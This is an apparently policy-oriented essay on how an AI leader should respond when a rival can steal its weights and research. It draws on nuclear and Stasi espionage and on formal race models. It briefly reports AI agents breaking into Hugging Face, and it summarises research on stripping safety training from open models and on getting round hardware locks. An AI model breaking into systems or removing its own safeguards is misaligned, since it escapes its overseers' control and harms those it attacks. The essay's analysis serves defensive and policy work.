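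Even information shared by an ally can go unused. Britain gave the United States the same 1941 report that the Soviet spies obtained. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British project had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied.

Most of the delay came from making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, which is the counterpart of compute in AI. Wellerstein says that making it is the bulk of the work in building a nuclear weapon and that the Soviet Union had to work out most of the process alone. In the American project, enriching uranium took about 60% of the budget. The United States and Britain also tried to keep uranium ore from other countries, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's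 high-grade supply. But the Soviet Union found uranium elsewhere. According to Ord, Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. More uranium came from mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, according to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books. Low-grade ore was too common for the restriction to work for long. Advanced chips are easier to restrict because very few companies can make them.

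Wellerstein thinks it is hard to say how much time the spies saved, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians credit espionage with saving the Soviets one to two years. The Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, so on that estimate the American lead would have been five or six years without the theft, which cut it by between a fifth and a third. That fits the counter-argument that a rival with the secrets but without the production capacity still finishes well behind.

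The four-year copying delay, however, is a poor guide to AI. Fuchs delivered instructions, and the Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use them, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. The atomic case is a closer match for stolen research results, but AI could make those easier to use too. Kurchatov had to have stolen results checked while hiding where they came from. A stolen model could check results for errors, and nobody would need to hide their source from it.

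### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a closer test of what happens after a leak ends. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for it in 1946. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos, wrote a memorandum in 1952 because he thought many people wrongly believed that the Soviet Union could have developed a usable weapon directly from these ideas. Bethe argued that American work in 1950 had shown the ideas to be wrong on every important point, so anyone who followed them would also have failed. Edward Teller, the bomb's main advocate, replied that the Soviet Union might have got much further than Bethe thought.

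American scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in spring 1951, more than a year after Fuchs confessed, and no known spy passed it on. They tested it in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same principle three years later, in November 1955. The gap had been four years for the atomic bomb, when the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos. It was a year shorter for the hydrogen bomb even though the Soviet Union apparently had no help from spies and the United States still had far more production capacity.

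This is evidence against the counter-argument, which predicts that the leader will pull away once it stops the leak. Two things probably explain the result. The Soviet Union had used the years of copying to build up its own laboratories and reactors, so it was a much stronger rival in 1950 than in 1945. The decisive step was also a single idea that a small group of good physicists could have, and American tests had shown that such an idea existed. In the terms used for AI research, λ was low. We can't infer λ for another field from one weapon, but an analyst should not assume that a rival will stop making discoveries when it stops receiving them.

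The history of the gas centrifuge, a machine that separates uranium by spinning it, also suggests that a well-funded project can miss the best idea. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges during the war. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later made them work with fairly minor changes, and according to Ord they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The wartime American project could afford to try every method in parallel but still missed this one. Ord thinks the teams had settled on a basic design too soon.

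### A numerical lead that was not decisive

After 1949 the two countries' arsenals grew at very different rates. The American totals below are rounded official figures, and the Soviet totals are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 60 to 1 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 | 12 to 1 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 12 to 1 |
| 1965 | 31,000 | 6,100 | 5 to 1 |

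The Soviet Union copied the design of the American atomic bomb but didn't match the number of American warheads until the late 1970s. An analyst who predicted in 1949 that greater production capacity would keep the United States ahead for decades would have been right.

But the lead was worth much less than those ratios suggest, because a few dozen bombs that can reach their targets may deter an attack almost as well as a few thousand. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later said that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads at the time, while the Soviet Union had 300. He still did not think a first strike was acceptable, because some Soviet weapons would have survived and destroyed American cities.

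The United States also gained little from the four years in which it alone had the bomb. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected the plan. Countries did not sign a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968. This is evidence against expecting a large lead in AI to bring a nonproliferation agreement, although an AI leader might have more to offer in exchange.

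An analyst should therefore estimate both how far behind the rival will be and how capable it must be to do what the leader fears. The length of the lead matters little if the leader fears harms that need few chips, such as cyberattacks, but it matters a great deal if the leader fears that the rival will build superintelligence first.

The comparison with warheads fails if AI research keeps producing new advantages. Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities, more bombs add little. But a leader with ten times as many AI researchers as its rival might invent a defence that makes the rival's weapons useless, which neither side in the Cold War managed against nuclear missiles.

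### East German industrial espionage

The atomic case is a single theft, and we can't observe what would have happened without the spies. Better data exist on East Germany's thefts. The Stasi, its secret police, kept an electronic database of the scientific and technical reports that its informants in the West sent home, and the database survived the collapse of the state by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate how much the thefts helped East Germany's economy.

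The Stasi labelled each report with keywords, which the two economists used to match 151,627 reports to 16 industrial sectors (Glitz and Meyersson 2017, the working-paper version). For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether West Germany's productivity advantage in a sector shrank over the next three years when the Stasi had received more reports about it. They adjusted for how far behind East Germany's sector started, and used patent applications to measure each country's own research.

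The Stasi may have sent spies to industries it expected to catch up anyway, or to ones it expected to fall behind. To account for this, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at reports that could be predicted from the informants already in place in 1970, and at the drop in reports when productive informants stopped work. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one. They also checked whether East German spying affected the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the stolen information, and found no clear effect.

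They concluded that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) values the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 2017 working paper implied that relative productivity would have been only about 6% lower. On either estimate, most of the gap between the two countries remained despite the espionage. The working paper reports that West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. Without the spies, it would have been 3.1 times as productive using the 6% estimate and 3.3 times using the 13.3% estimate.

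Computers and electronics are the closest parallel to AI because they changed so fast. About two-thirds of the reports concerned this sector, the one in which East Germany most wanted to lead. West German productivity in the sector still rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Without espionage, the ratio would have reached an estimated 6.6, according to the working paper.

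Two of the paper's other findings are less comforting for an AI leader. The Stasi gave its top grade to only 2.8% of the reports it assessed for quality, yet these seem to have produced most of the gain. A leader could therefore block nearly all of a spy's material and still lose the most valuable part. Stolen information also helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany, probably because East German engineers in those sectors knew how to use it. Chinese AI developers are much closer to the leading American companies than East German industry was to West Germany's.

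### What copying did to the thief's own research

East German companies applied for fewer patents after more stolen reports arrived in their sector. Stolen technology seems to have replaced some of their own research. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

Historians have judged the programme more harshly than the economists, who consider it a success. *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008) reports that Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files, concluded that spying did little to help East Germany overtake the West and that the country should have invested in innovation. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the country's most capable spies, who obtained forbidden samples of Toshiba and Intel chips. East German industry still could not close the gap. Both views can be right,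 because a programme can repay its cost many times over and still leave the country behind.

In AI, this effect would reduce the rival's hidden research and so preserve more of the leader's lead. However, patents are an imperfect measure of research, and East German managers had no competitors to beat. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another and publish original work, so theft may not lead them to do less research of their own.

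The East German figures don't measure recovery after a leak, because the spying continued until the state collapsed. They also come from a planned economy that used many things badly, whether or not they were stolen. The Stasi was also slow. In the last years of the database, it typically took about four months to grade reports that it didn't grade on the day they arrived. An AI model could sort the same reports in an afternoon and then help engineers apply them, which would remove much of the copying delay.

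### IBM's computers and the one-megabit chip

IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in 1964. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy it and drop most of their own designs, partly to run Western software. By 1970, East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including a System/360, according to research by Macrakis that Glitz and Meyersson cite. By 1973 the East German company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. Soviet factories began producing copies at about the same time, some eight years after IBM's announcement. IBM had already introduced the next generation, System/370, in 1970.

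In this case, the stolen software corresponds to model weights and the computers to chips. Engineers could copy a program in minutes, but they had to manufacture the machines to run it. The copiers also let IBM decide what they would build next when they adopted its design, so they could improve their factories and still remain a generation behind.

Memory chips were even harder to copy. In November 1986 the head of the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit chip. Informants delivered a sample in June 1988 and the manufacturing technology that September. By then, Japanese companies were making such chips in large numbers. East Germany produced samples of its own but never came close to Japan's volume. Spies could not supply a factory workforce that knew how to make the chips reliably.

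### Why stolen designs may be hard to use

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, although it could steal plans over the internet. Much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and never wrote it down. A thief who has the drawings must still acquire this knowledge by building, testing and failing.

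Even a nearly exact copy of a modern aircraft may be a bad aircraft. The Gillis wrote in War on the Rocks that a modern aircraft needs years of testing, because even a very minor flaw can make it fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures.

But a copy can be worth having even if it is worse than the original. Jeffrey Ladish (2024) points out in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 and built a similar-looking fighter. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with Russian engines, and later versions have Chinese ones. Outside analysts estimate that China has several hundred J-20s, more than the number of F-22s the United States ever built. The J-20 may well be inferior to the F-22, and nobody outside China knows how much theft contributed to it. But the complexity of stealth fighters seems to have delayed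 China by years, not prevented it from building them.

The Gillis' argument hardly applies to model weights. A copied file is identical to the original, a thief can confirm this in minutes, and using it takes little of the developer's experience. Ladish reports that his group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Training methods depend more on experience, such as knowing why a large training run has begun to go wrong. A stolen model that can do AI research could supply some of that experience, particularly if it had worked on the leader's own training runs, whereas a stolen battleship or fighter could not provide the experience needed to build the next one.

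The argument applies much better to chipmaking, where a tiny flaw at one of hundreds of steps can ruin the product. Tacit knowledge therefore protects the leader's advantage in compute better than it protects the models. AI may help a rival learn to make chips sooner, but the rival's engineers would still have to install machines, run trial batches and wait for the results. If that takes even three years, the chips will come too late to help in a one-year takeoff.

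## Decide what to do while the rival can see everything

Most of the spying described above ended by accident, when a spy changed jobs or a state collapsed. An AI leader that knows a rival is watching can plan how to end the leak. Until then, it can put nearly all its compute into defence first, split its compute between defence and research, halt its most advanced research until it is secure, carry on as before and rely on its chips, or negotiate with the rival.

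### What each choice does to the lead

Suppose the leader needs 12 more months of full-speed research to reach the capability level that matters. Secure buildings and staff vetting will take nine months, however many chips the leader has. Repairing its software will take three months with all its compute, and proportionally longer with less. Copying takes a month and λ is 0.5. A quarter of the rival's own research is original while the leader is doing research, and all of it is while the leader is doing none.

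The lead formula then gives these leads in months. A minus sign means that the rival finishes first.

| Choice | Leader finishes after | Lead if *k* = 2 | Lead if *k* = 5 | Lead if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, with almost nothing for defence | 12 months | 1 at most | 1 at most | 1 at most |
| Split, with a third for defence until the leak closes | 14 months | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| All compute into defence for three months, then research | 15 months | −1 | 5 | 12 |
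| No frontier research until the leak closes | 21 months | −4 | 6 | 17 |

Research that the rival can see moves both sides forward, so it uses up work that the leader could later have used to pull ahead. Each month of such research at full speed shortens the lead by *k*^λ − 1 months, plus a quarter of a month for the rival's original findings. A month without research shortens it by one month, because the rival keeps working while the leader stops.

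A leader with five times the rival's compute loses about 1.5 months of lead for each month it does research the rival can see, which is more than it would lose in a month of halting. But a halt also gives the rival time to finish copying, which adds a one-time loss of 2.2 months. Halting therefore preserves more of the lead only if it lasts more than four and a half months. If the leader has less than about three times the rival's compute, halting never preserves more of the lead than continuing.

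These results depend heavily on the assumption that security takes nine months. If it took 15 months, a leader that had five times its rival's compute and halted its research would finish at about the same time as the rival. The same leader would finish before the leak closed if it split its compute instead.

### Defence first, or some of each

The split and the defence-first plan give similar leads because the buildings take nine months either way. But defence first repairs the software six months sooner, which could make weights harder to steal and sabotage harder to carry out while the buildings are still going up.

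On the other hand, the leader's models would improve more slowly at first, so they would find and repair fewer flaws. The rival can also read the repairs and apply them to its own systems. The leader's spies would then learn less about the rival, just when the leader needs to know whether the rival is still seeing its results.

Once the software is no longer the slowest job, extra chips do not bring the closing date forward. Safety research is probably the best use for them, because the leader loses little if the rival's AI becomes safer too. Some safety methods also make models more useful, as training on human feedback did, so the research would still help the rival improve its models' usefulness.

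Other uses of compute and talent would help the leader's country without advancing the most capable models. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises 23 policy ideas from IFP for a time when AI increasingly automates AI research. These ideas could let a government move compute and talent towards running finished models, building applications and making society more resilient. The rival could copy the applications too, but it would need chips to run them.

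### Halting frontier research

A halt works best for a leader that has far more compute than its rival and can finish its security work within a known time. The halt also has to cover every project in the country, because if one company stops and its competitors carry on, the rival can spy on those competitors instead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues against one company stopping alone. It discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post estimates that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%. More probably, the company's researchers would go elsewhere and its cloud providers would find other customers, so the leading project might even speed up. A government could prevent this by stopping all its AI companies at once, but it would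 have to be willing to act against some of its most valuable businesses.

The timing of a halt also matters. In an online discussion of model theft, one participant doubted that a leader that had not prepared its security would naturally pause to install it, especially if powerful AI arrived soon, and thought such a pause might come at the wrong moment. Time is more useful once AI can do much of the safety research, and a leader that has used up its lead on construction work may have none left by then.

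### Carrying on

Continuing development while the rival can see everything makes sense mainly when takeoff will end before any security work could finish. Security work would then add nothing to the lead, and pausing would let the rival finish first. The leader would finish at most a few weeks ahead, but it could still run more copies of the same AI than the rival.

That may be enough to keep a military or economic advantage, but it leaves little time for safety work. A leader that carries on should at least make the changes that need few chips and might lengthen the copying delay, such as cutting staff access and limiting outgoing data.

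### Negotiating while exposed

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and use a mathematical model to examine why such an agreement would be hard to reach.

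In their model, two firms advance a technology, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. At some point the risk is high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. If each sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes past that point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. A firm will also keep going if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

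More transparency does not always help. When news arrives fairly quickly, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, faster news can rule out an early stop, and only even faster news can make one possible again.

In the model, both firms can see each other equally well, but a watched leader sees much less than its rival does. The rival would know within days whether the leader had stopped, so the leader's promise to stop would be unusually believable. But the leader could not check whether the rival had stopped too, so it should ask for inspections or for monitoring of the rival's chips before it offers a long halt.

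Exposure also weakens the leader's bargaining position. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. A rival that can already read those discoveries has no reason to give up anything for them. The leader can still offer access to chips or a share of what its AI produces, and it can offer its discoveries again once it has closed the leak.

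An agreement could also replace spying with controlled access. *AI 2040 transparency plan* assumes a deal between the United States and China that does not require them to trust each other. It addresses who should see algorithmic secrets, who should have live access to datacentres, and how soon others should learn about new training runs. A leader could use the same questions to decide what it wants in return for letting the rival keep some access.

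### Research the rival can see but hardly use

According to the original counter-argument, two kinds of research would favour the leader even if the rival could see everything. One is finding ways to make AI run faster on a type of chip owned almost entirely by the leader's country. The other is finding a way to build models that nobody can retrain for different goals without wrecking their abilities.

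Chip-specific research is the more practical of the two, because chips differ in the kinds of arithmetic they do efficiently. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) compared ten AI chips and found that only two could work directly with four-bit whole numbers, a compact way to store weights. Other chips can imitate a missing feature in software, but often use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy to do so. The comparison is over two years old, and newer chips support different formats.

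If such methods gave the leader the equivalent of 50% more compute and did not help the rival, a fivefold advantage would become 7.5-fold. In the earlier case with eight months of takeoff left, the lead would grow from 12 months to about 17. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because an engineer who sees why a method works on one chip may be able to adapt it to another, and AI could do much of that work.

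How much a method helps the rival also depends on the chip it is designed for. Methods for common Nvidia chips would help Chinese companies, which have smuggled or rented many of them. Methods for a chip that the leader's country designs for its own use and does not sell would help the rival less, but they would leave the leader less free to move work between its own datacentres.

### Models that resist retraining

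Researchers have tried for several years to build models whose safeguards survive retraining. Most of this work concerns open models, which anybody can download and alter. Some methods are meant to make the safeguards hard to remove, and others to make the model lose its abilities if somebody tries.

Protections against tampering have not held up well. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had specially protected. Testers could make every model comply with harmful requests while it lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often claimed their protections resisted thousands of training steps, while independent testers found that the best withstood only several hundred.

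*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about protections that stop a model from giving harmful answers without removing the harmful knowledge. Both papers test refusals. A leader would need a model that keeps its goals even when a state with thousands of engineers tries to change them. That is harder than preserving refusals, so the failures in these papers suggest it is a long way off.

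Even if the method worked, the leader would want to keep improving its models, so it would need copies it could still retrain, and the rival would steal those instead. The method would also prevent anyone from easily correcting a model that the leader had given the wrong goals by mistake. And it would protect only the weights, so a rival with the training recipe and enough chips could build its own model without the protection.

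### Tying models to hardware

A leader could instead try to make stolen weights useless on the rival's machines. Clifford and colleagues call this locking and describe two forms. A soft lock makes the model run more slowly or less accurately on other chips. A hard lock scrambles the weights so that only a particular chip, or type of chip, can restore them.

They showed that both forms could work with little loss of speed, but they say that none of their locks provides security by itself and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough access could get round them. They also assumed a thief who has the model but not the authorised hardware, whereas a rival inside the leader's datacentres may be able to use both.

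*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie a model to particular hardware. Nvidia's H100 can keep a model encrypted except inside authorised hardware. Another approach uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that a model runs correctly only on its own chip. The company Taalas goes furthest by building the weights permanently into the chip. Its chips reportedly produce about 17,000 word fragments a second for each user, around ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip.

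A model permanently built into a chip is hard to steal from the finished chip, but the leader must first have the weights in a file to design the chip, and a rival that can read the file does not need the chip. The leader also cannot update the model, so it would soon become obsolete during takeoff. This approach could suit a system with a fixed job, such as checking outgoing data. For research models, the leader would do better to use hardware encryption as one of several defences, since encryption may at least lengthen the copying delay.

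### Whether better security worsens a race

Everything so far assumes that the leader should close the leak if it can. Some people who work on AI safety are not sure that would be good for everyone. *D0TheMath's Shortform* says that better security at AI laboratories is probably bad if the main worry is great-power conflict.

The fullest version of the dispute is in the online discussion of model theft. It began with a claim that nobody must be able to steal a model capable of starting a dash to superhuman AI, because several parties would then feel pressure to rush. One participant questioned this by imagining two countries that are equally advanced, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If being behind would be terrible, both will speed up, see each other do so, and speed up again. Countries that could inspect each other's models would have less to fear, so the participant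 thought the best outcome might be for major nations to have access to competing models.

The same participant also argued that easy theft makes winning less valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports this with a model of two states racing towards superintelligence. In the model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when the states are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

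The participant who devised the example of countries X and Y replied that counting another country's nuclear weapons does not give you any, whereas stealing its AI gives you the AI, which can help build the next one. In the example, the theft cut the time X had to negotiate and work on safety before it had to worry about Y from about 17 months to about five. A country also gains little from more bombs once it has several thousand, but one that stops improving its AI may fear that its opponent will continue.

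A third participant thought the main question was when the company would be secured. In this person's scenario, a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the company, too late to prevent the loss, and races to stay ahead of a rival that now has a powerful research tool. A leader whose rival can see everything is in much the same position, which is an argument for preparing earlier.

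The sceptic of security was not confident either way, and expected states to keep stealing models whatever developers did. The argument about rewards also applies better to companies than to governments. A company earns less from a model that others can copy, but a government may want to be ahead for reasons other than profit.

The leader might give both sides some of what they want by letting the rival query its best model while keeping the weights. But the rival could not easily tell whether it was using the best model or one the leader had deliberately weakened. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* raises the same problem for companies that give competitors access to their internal models, and adds that a company could restrict use by charging absurd prices. Access would also let the rival distil the model.

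### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how information affects an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because being careful slows a team down. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the team's level of safety, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everybody.

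A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that suits it best given what the others choose. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
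|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that does not know where it stands has no special reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception in the second row, where capability matters little and enmity is low. In that case, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself.

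When everyone knows everything, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ (delta) is its margin over the second team. At that level the second team has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety. Much of the dispute about theft is over how it changes Δ and *e*. A stolen model shrinks the margin, which makes the leader less careful, but shared access may also make losing less frightening, which lowers *e* and makes the leader more careful. If theft cuts the margin from 0.6 to 0.1 and *e* stays at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 90%. It would stay at 40% only if *e* fell to a sixth of its former value. Spying on an enemy seems unlikely to reduce hostility that much, though an agreement to share might.

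The model's assumptions limit what we can conclude from it. It treats information and capability as separate, but theft gives a rival both. None of its three cases matches a watched leader, whose rival knows about both sides while the leader knows mainly about itself. Each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't respond to what another team does later, and the team with the highest score always wins.

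Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed the last assumption by letting luck affect the outcome. They found that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. States compete less when they discover that the gap between them is wide, but cut safety drastically when they discover that it is narrow. The harm from discovering a narrow gap outweighs the benefit from discovering a wide one only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. That could be true in a fast takeoff, and theft keeps the gap narrow, so the original warning may still apply to a leader whose rival can see everything.

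Closing the leak is also dangerous, because a rival that loses its view falls behind and could well take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and their unsafe choices followed the state of the competition more than the level of risk. Individuals in an experiment are poor stand-ins for governments, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of states, finds the opposite effect in some cases. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, which theft helps it do.

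On balance, closing the leak looks better than leaving it open, provided the leader offers some other way to check what it is doing. The rival reasonably fears a hidden breakthrough, and inspections could reduce that fear without handing over a model that can do AI research. They might also make the rival less tempted to sabotage the leader under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

### Matching the choice to the estimates

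An analyst can use the earlier estimates to choose what to do. The thresholds are rough because they come from the example at the start of this section.

| What the estimates show | Best choice |
|---|---|
| *k*^λ well above 2, and security done in under a year | Defence first, then hold back frontier research until the leak closes |
| *k*^λ near 2, and security done before takeoff ends | Defence first or a split, then research |
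| *k*^λ below about 1.75 | A split, with early negotiation because the lead will be small |
| Security finishes after takeoff would end | Negotiate a joint slowdown, and make cheap security changes meanwhile |
| Signs of tampering with models or datacentres | Stop using the affected systems and rebuild before doing anything else |

If λ might be either 0.5 or 1, a leader with three times the rival's compute has a *k*^λ between 1.7 and 3. In either case, it should start with defence. It can wait to decide whether to halt for longer until the software work is nearly done, when it will know more about how quickly its AI completes security work and how long the buildings will take.

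Some observations should make the leader change course. If the closing date keeps slipping, the leader should resume research or seek an agreement, because a halt sets the leader back further every month. It should also resume if the rival obtains enough new chips to bring *k*^λ below the threshold. If the rival's newest model uses a good method that the leader has never seen, more of the rival's research is original than the leader assumed, and the leader has overestimated its lead.

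If a planted false result turns up in the rival's work after the leak has supposedly closed, the exposure period has not ended. The leader should then hold back its most valuable research again while it looks for the remaining route. If the rival visibly slows down and accepts inspections, the leader can slow down too. If the leader's own AI starts to act against its developers, the leader should stop developing it, even if that means losing the lead, because an AI it cannot control would defeat the purpose of finishing first.
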